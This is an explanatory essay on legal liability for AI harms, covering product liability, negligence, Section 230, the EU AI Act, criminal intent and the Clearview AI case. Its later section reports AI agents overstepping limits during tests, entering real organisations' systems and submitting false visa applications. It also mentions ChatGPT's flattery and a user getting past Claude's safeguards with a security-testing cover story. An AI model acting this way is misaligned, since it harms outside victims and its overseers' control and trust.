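Detailed logs help a provider catch abusers and work out why an accident happened, but they also contain private information. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a thief or a curious employee could read the logged conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes or combine records, because research on deanonymisation has shown that such protections can fail.

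How much logging harms privacy depends on whose activity the log records. Police search logs mainly record what officers do with the cameras, so they can expose an officer who is stalking someone without adding much to what the police know about other drivers. A chatbot's logs contain the private conversations of all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Deleting all the logs quickly would protect those users but could destroy evidence of an extortion campaign that investigators discover months later. A provider could reduce this conflict by deleting ordinary conversations after a few days and keeping suspicious ones longer under stricter access controls, though it would still keep some innocent conversations and delete some criminal ones.

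Even when privacy is not at stake, a more sensitive monitor can overwhelm the staff who respond to incidents, because Sidhu and colleagues note that people have to check large numbers of alerts. Chen and colleagues attribute 3.8% of the serious incidents at Microsoft to malfunctions in the filters that block harmful requests. The filters either let harmful content through or blocked legitimate requests.

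Protection against attackers can also make a system worse for ordinary users. Engineers sometimes train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool, but Lin and colleagues warn that doing this aggressively may reduce accuracy or fairness on normal inputs. Differential privacy can also reduce accuracy. Engineers should therefore repeat their tests by group after adding each security or privacy measure, in case it has made the system less accurate for a small group of patients or customers.

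Lin and colleagues observe that making a model's workings more transparent helps engineers find faults but may also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Outside researchers found the fault in the hospital score only because they had unusually full access to its data. But publishing the exact rules a bank uses to detect fraud would help criminals avoid detection. A company can give vetted auditors detailed access without publishing everything, although the public then has to trust the auditors and the company that chose them.

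## How the law treats accidents, foreseeable misuse and crime

The laws that apply to AI harms differ greatly in how much intent they require, and several require none. Suppose the man who tricked the pharmacy's assistant goes to his former wife's address and injures her. A prosecutor who charges him has to prove something about his state of mind. If the woman sues the company that built the assistant, she may have to prove only that the company was careless or that its product was unsafe.

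### Strict liability for defective software

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly applies this rule to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A directive from 1985 still governs older products, but an update or continued learning can change an AI system so much that it counts as a new product.

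The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every possible side effect in a warning. It also cannot blame the unpredictability of machine learning, because a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

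The definition of damage is much narrower. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of personal files. Only people, not companies, can claim. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. The pharmacy customer whose HIV medication the assistant revealed to a stranger would therefore have no claim for the disclosure alone, though she might have one if it led to diagnosed depression.

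A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because another person's act helped a defect cause the damage. Suppose a court found the pharmacy's assistant defective because anyone with a date of birth could get past its identity check. The provider would owe the injured woman full compensation, even though her former husband chose to attack her. If the pharmacy had put its own name on the assistant and presented itself as the manufacturer, she could claim the whole sum from either company. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but a company cannot reduce it through its terms of use.

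The directive also helps victims prove claims about systems whose workings they cannot see. Once a claim is plausible, the company must hand over relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to disprove the defect or the link.

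A manufacturer can still avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, which roughly matches "unforeseeable" on the scale from the pharmacy example. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, and member states may remove this defence for some products. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

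### Negligence and the user's crime

US law also has strict product liability, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, not a product. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the families suing OpenAI are testing that view by claiming that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. Many plaintiffs also claim negligence and must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused their injury by breaching it.

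In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the required level of care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that sending a code to each customer's phone would cost the pharmacy $40,000 a year. Without the codes, it can expect 20 wrongful disclosures a year, each causing $5,000 of harm on average. The codes cost less than the $100,000 of harm they would prevent, so leaving them out is negligent. Courts use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, not the risk that became obvious later.

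Most harms in the "foreseeable but missed" position could therefore count as negligence, while unforeseeable harms could not. A company that knew of a serious risk and accepted it without good reason may have been reckless, which can lead to punitive damages. Abungu (2026) points out that AI systems make this approach harder to apply, because the same unpredictability that lets them discover new solutions can cause harm in ways no human foresaw. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted each step. For example, a developer that gives an agent hacking tools can foresee that it might break into a system, even without knowing which password it will find.

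A user's crime may relieve a careless company of liability to the victim, in which case lawyers call the crime a superseding cause. But most US courts today hold that a company can be liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if it could reasonably have foreseen that the crime might happen. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a crime also does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The pharmacy's identity check exists to stop impostors, so if the check was weak, the fact that an impostor lied would be a weak defense.

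The lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting will test how far this reasoning extends to chatbots. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the complaint alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about the busiest times near the student union, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might be needed. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies that it could have known his plans, as Law360 reported. Because many people ask when a building is busy, much depends on whether the rest of the conversation would have alarmed a reasonable observer. It is foreseeable that some user will eventually plan a shooting, but that does not show that OpenAI could have recognised the alleged plan in this case.

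The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that there is little justification for making a company pay if it took sensible precautions and a user deliberately got around them. That argument would help Anthropic if a victim of the extortionist sued, because the extortionist used a cover story about security testing. It would help xAI much less, because many Grok users got sexualised pictures by asking in one plain sentence.

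A court may also divide responsibility. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* predicts that someone else's intervening act will usually reduce a developer's liability without removing it. Suppose a jury puts a victim's losses at $1 million and assigns 80% of the fault to a criminal and 20% to a provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $200,000. In a state with joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the provider if the criminal has no money. The EU directive would likewise let her collect in full from the manufacturer of a defective product.

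### Does Section 230 protect what an AI system writes?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 rules out claims that treat an online service as the publisher of someone else's words, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Someone defamed in a post on X can therefore usually sue the person who wrote it but not X, however careless X was. The protection covers only information that another person provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information counts as one of its providers.

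A chatbot composes new text, so its answers are hard to describe as someone else's information. When the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* appeared, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. A company would have a better argument for protection if its model had repeated a passage from a web page, though even small changes to the passage can create a new claim. In Germany, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported that a Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content, partly because the connection appeared in none of the linked sources.

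Grok's images are a mixed case because the user supplied the request and often chose another person's photograph, but Grok made the new picture. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says the three Tennessee teenagers' suit could test where the protection ends. A proposed class action by four other people may take longer to reach that question. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wants to move that case from California to Texas.

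Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by how they frame a claim. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that claims about a system's design or safety features have sometimes gone ahead, while claims that treat a service as a publisher still face strong defences. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). A company in those states with a good defence may therefore have to pay for more of a lawsuit before it wins.

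### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Liability rules provide compensation after a harm. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for dangers beforehand, and Article 3 defines two kinds of use they must consider. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside this purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

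Misuse in this sense does not require a bad motive. Suppose a provider sells a tool for ranking applicants for sales jobs. One recruiter uses it to choose nurses because she assumes it works for any job. Another uses it to find and reject applicants who are likely to become pregnant. Both uses are predictable departures from the intended purpose, but only the second is deliberate misuse.

Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update the assessment using evidence from actual use. A provider therefore cannot leave an obvious misuse out of its assessment by prohibiting it in the instructions. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving deployers adequate technical information, so it does not make the provider answerable for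 everything a determined criminal might do.

The duty is not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems in eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into products with their own EU safety rules, have until August 2028. Some parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026.

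### Crimes that depend on intent

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Some of its offences also require an intent to defraud or extort, and the federal crime of wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud. The person who used Claude Code to steal records and demand Bitcoin easily fits these definitions, and using an AI agent to carry out the acts is no defence.

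Bad intent is not always enough for a conviction, though. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a law-enforcement database for a licence plate. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database and the law did not cover his improper motive. An officer who uses a valid login to look up his former wife's car may escape the same charge. Prosecutors must then rely on stalking laws, misconduct in office or state computer-crime laws, which differ from state to state.

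The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, creates a crime and a separate duty that does not depend on intent. It is a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is a real photograph or a realistic AI fake. If the person shown is an adult, the publisher must have intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person shown is a child, the publisher must have meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Making an image without publishing it is not an offence under this Act, although other laws prohibit sexual images of children.

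Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Victims do not have to identify who posted the image or prove the poster's intent, but they do have to find the image first. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would also fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image.

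Neither part of the Act makes a company liable for offering a tool that makes such images, but a Minnesota law does. In September 2026 a federal judge let the state enforce that law while xAI's challenge continues, so officials can fine companies that enable the creation of AI-generated nudes of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

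Prosecutors may also try to hold an AI company responsible for a user's crime. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and accused ChatGPT of acting as an accomplice in the university shooting. An accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime, and a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove intent unless somebody at OpenAI knew about the plan.

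### When no person intended the act

When an AI agent does something that would otherwise be a crime, laws that depend on intent may not apply to anyone. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. Techdirt observed that the challenge is working out which person. When Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests, the staff running the tests had meant to attack only a simulated network. Nobody at Anthropic meant to give the State Department false information when a model submitted 20 visa applications.

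Civil law fills part of this gap. A negligence claim does not require intent, and it covers carelessness such as leaving an internet connection open during a hacking test. Staff who learn that an agent is attacking a real company and let it continue may also have the intent that criminal law requires. Victims are most likely to go without a remedy if they cannot trace the agent or if its developer took reasonable care.

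The EU's new product-liability rules would have done little for the victims of the 2026 tests, because most were organisations, which cannot claim under the rules, and some of the models had never been on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches to harm from AI agents: ordinary liability, some immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and a compensation scheme that pays victims regardless of fault. The compensation scheme would most directly help victims who cannot prove anyone's intent or carelessness. But it would give companies little reason to prevent the next incident unless those with worse records paid more into it.

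### Clearview AI and the use of photographs for a new purpose

Data-protection law can apply even when a system works properly and no outsider has abused it. Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites and built a search engine for faces. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get matching photographs with links to their source pages. The company and its customers use the system as designed, but the people in the photographs had posted them for friends, colleagues or clients, and most never knew that Clearview had copied them.

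Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

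Suppose a university publishes a photograph of a student at her graduation to celebrate her degree. Reusing it in next year's prospectus is fairly close to that purpose, though the university should still tell her. Using it to identify her at a protest has almost no connection with the original purpose. She would not expect that use, a numerical description of her face is specially protected biometric data, and a mistaken match could lead to her arrest.

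A company that copies personal data for its own purpose needs its own legal basis for doing so, even if anyone can view the data. European regulators found that Clearview had none for the photographs it copied. Clearview could object that it did not change the photographs' purpose, since it never collected them for the original one, but it would still need a legal basis for its own use.

In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million, and Italy's decision listed purpose limitation among the principles the company had violated. In May of that year the UK's Information Commissioner fined it just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French regulator's order, and the Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Such fines are hard to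 collect from a company with no office in Europe.

Clearview mainly argues that the UK regulator has no power over it. The UK version of the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and warns that a deletion order could end its business. The company also argues that its work for foreign governments falls outside the regulation.

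A first tribunal agreed in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal allowed part of the Commissioner's appeal and brought Clearview's activities back within the regulation. Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, argues that a private company serving a foreign state does not acquire any immunity that state may have (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If the judges decide that Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, the appeal fails. If they accept Clearview's argument about foreign clients, other companies could rely on it to sell data about people in the UK to police forces abroad.

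None of this requires proof that Clearview wanted to hurt anyone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a GDPR fine requires an intentional or negligent violation, but a company can be fined even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned the use of AI to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies regardless of what the customer plans to do with the database.

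### How much should providers have to pay for?

The strongest reason to make providers liable is that they can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Lawfare explains that the threat of court judgments and costly settlements can push companies towards safer practices. Liability also moves the cost of an accident from the victim to the company that profits from the product. In October 2026, several members of the European Parliament called for the return of the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger: "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages." She wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied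 that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

The comparison with a charger works well for a chatbot that harms an ordinary user, but less well for a general tool that a criminal misuses, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If providers had to pay for every crime their models assisted, they might stop their models from helping with much legitimate security work.

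Liability for criminal misuse could discourage developers from releasing open models, even when the benefits exceed the harm. Suppose a free model brings $50 million of benefits to hospitals, schools and small firms, and criminals use it to cause $1 million of harm. A company that sells access could cover the $1 million through its prices, but a developer that earns nothing from the model might withhold it to avoid the bill, and the public would lose a net $49 million. If the figures were reversed, exempting the developer from liability would leave victims to pay for a release that should not have happened.

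The European Union exempts free and open-source software from liability for defects when a developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds the software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in it. The exemption would protect a volunteer more clearly than a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, that the threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. For example, Anthropic's review of its own test runs produced evidence that a victim could use against the company. This is a good argument for adding rules such as mandatory incident reports and outside inspections, so that a company cannot protect itself by not investigating. It is a weaker argument for removing liability, because a company facing neither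 lawsuits nor inspections would have even less reason to investigate.

On balance, the case for liability is strongest when a misuse is easy to predict and prevent. For example, X could have stopped strangers from using Grok to edit a woman's photographs without making Grok less useful for much else. The case is weaker when a user works hard to get around reasonable safeguards. For open models, a negligence rule seems fairer than strict liability because it would judge developers on the testing and precautions they could have taken before releasing the model and losing control of it.

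### Who could be liable in the seven cases

Victims often cannot sue the person most to blame. Anthropic publicly identified the extortionist only by a code number, so a patient whose records were stolen may have a better chance against the hospital that failed to protect those records. The table lists the most likely claims under current US and EU law. Some of the rules are too new to apply to the original events, and a court could reject any of the claims.

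| Case | Who could be liable | Main rules | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | The hospital or the manufacturer | US health-discrimination rules; negligence if a patient's health suffered | Not for negligence; it matters more under Title VI since HHS ended disparate-impact liability |
| ChatGPT's flattery | OpenAI | Product liability, negligence and consumer protection | No, but proof of it could increase damages |
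| Personal information exposed by language models | The developer, or a person who uses a model to find someone | GDPR for the developer; stalking or harassment law for the searcher | A GDPR fine needs at least negligence; stalking usually requires intent |
| Licence-plate cameras | Police and their employers for wrongful stops; an officer who tracks a partner | Constitutional limits on searches and arrests; stalking and state computer-crime laws | Usually not for a wrongful stop; yes for stalking |
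| Grok's sexualised images | The user, X and xAI | Take It Down Act, data protection, consumer protection and the EU nudification ban | The user must publish knowingly; the removal duty and the EU ban do not depend on intent |
| Extortion with Claude | The extortionist; possibly Anthropic or an organisation with poor security | Hacking and extortion law; negligence and data protection | Yes for the extortionist; no for the others |
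| Agents that act without instructions | The developer or the operator | Negligence; hacking or fraud law if a person meant it to happen | Not for negligence; usually yes for a crime |
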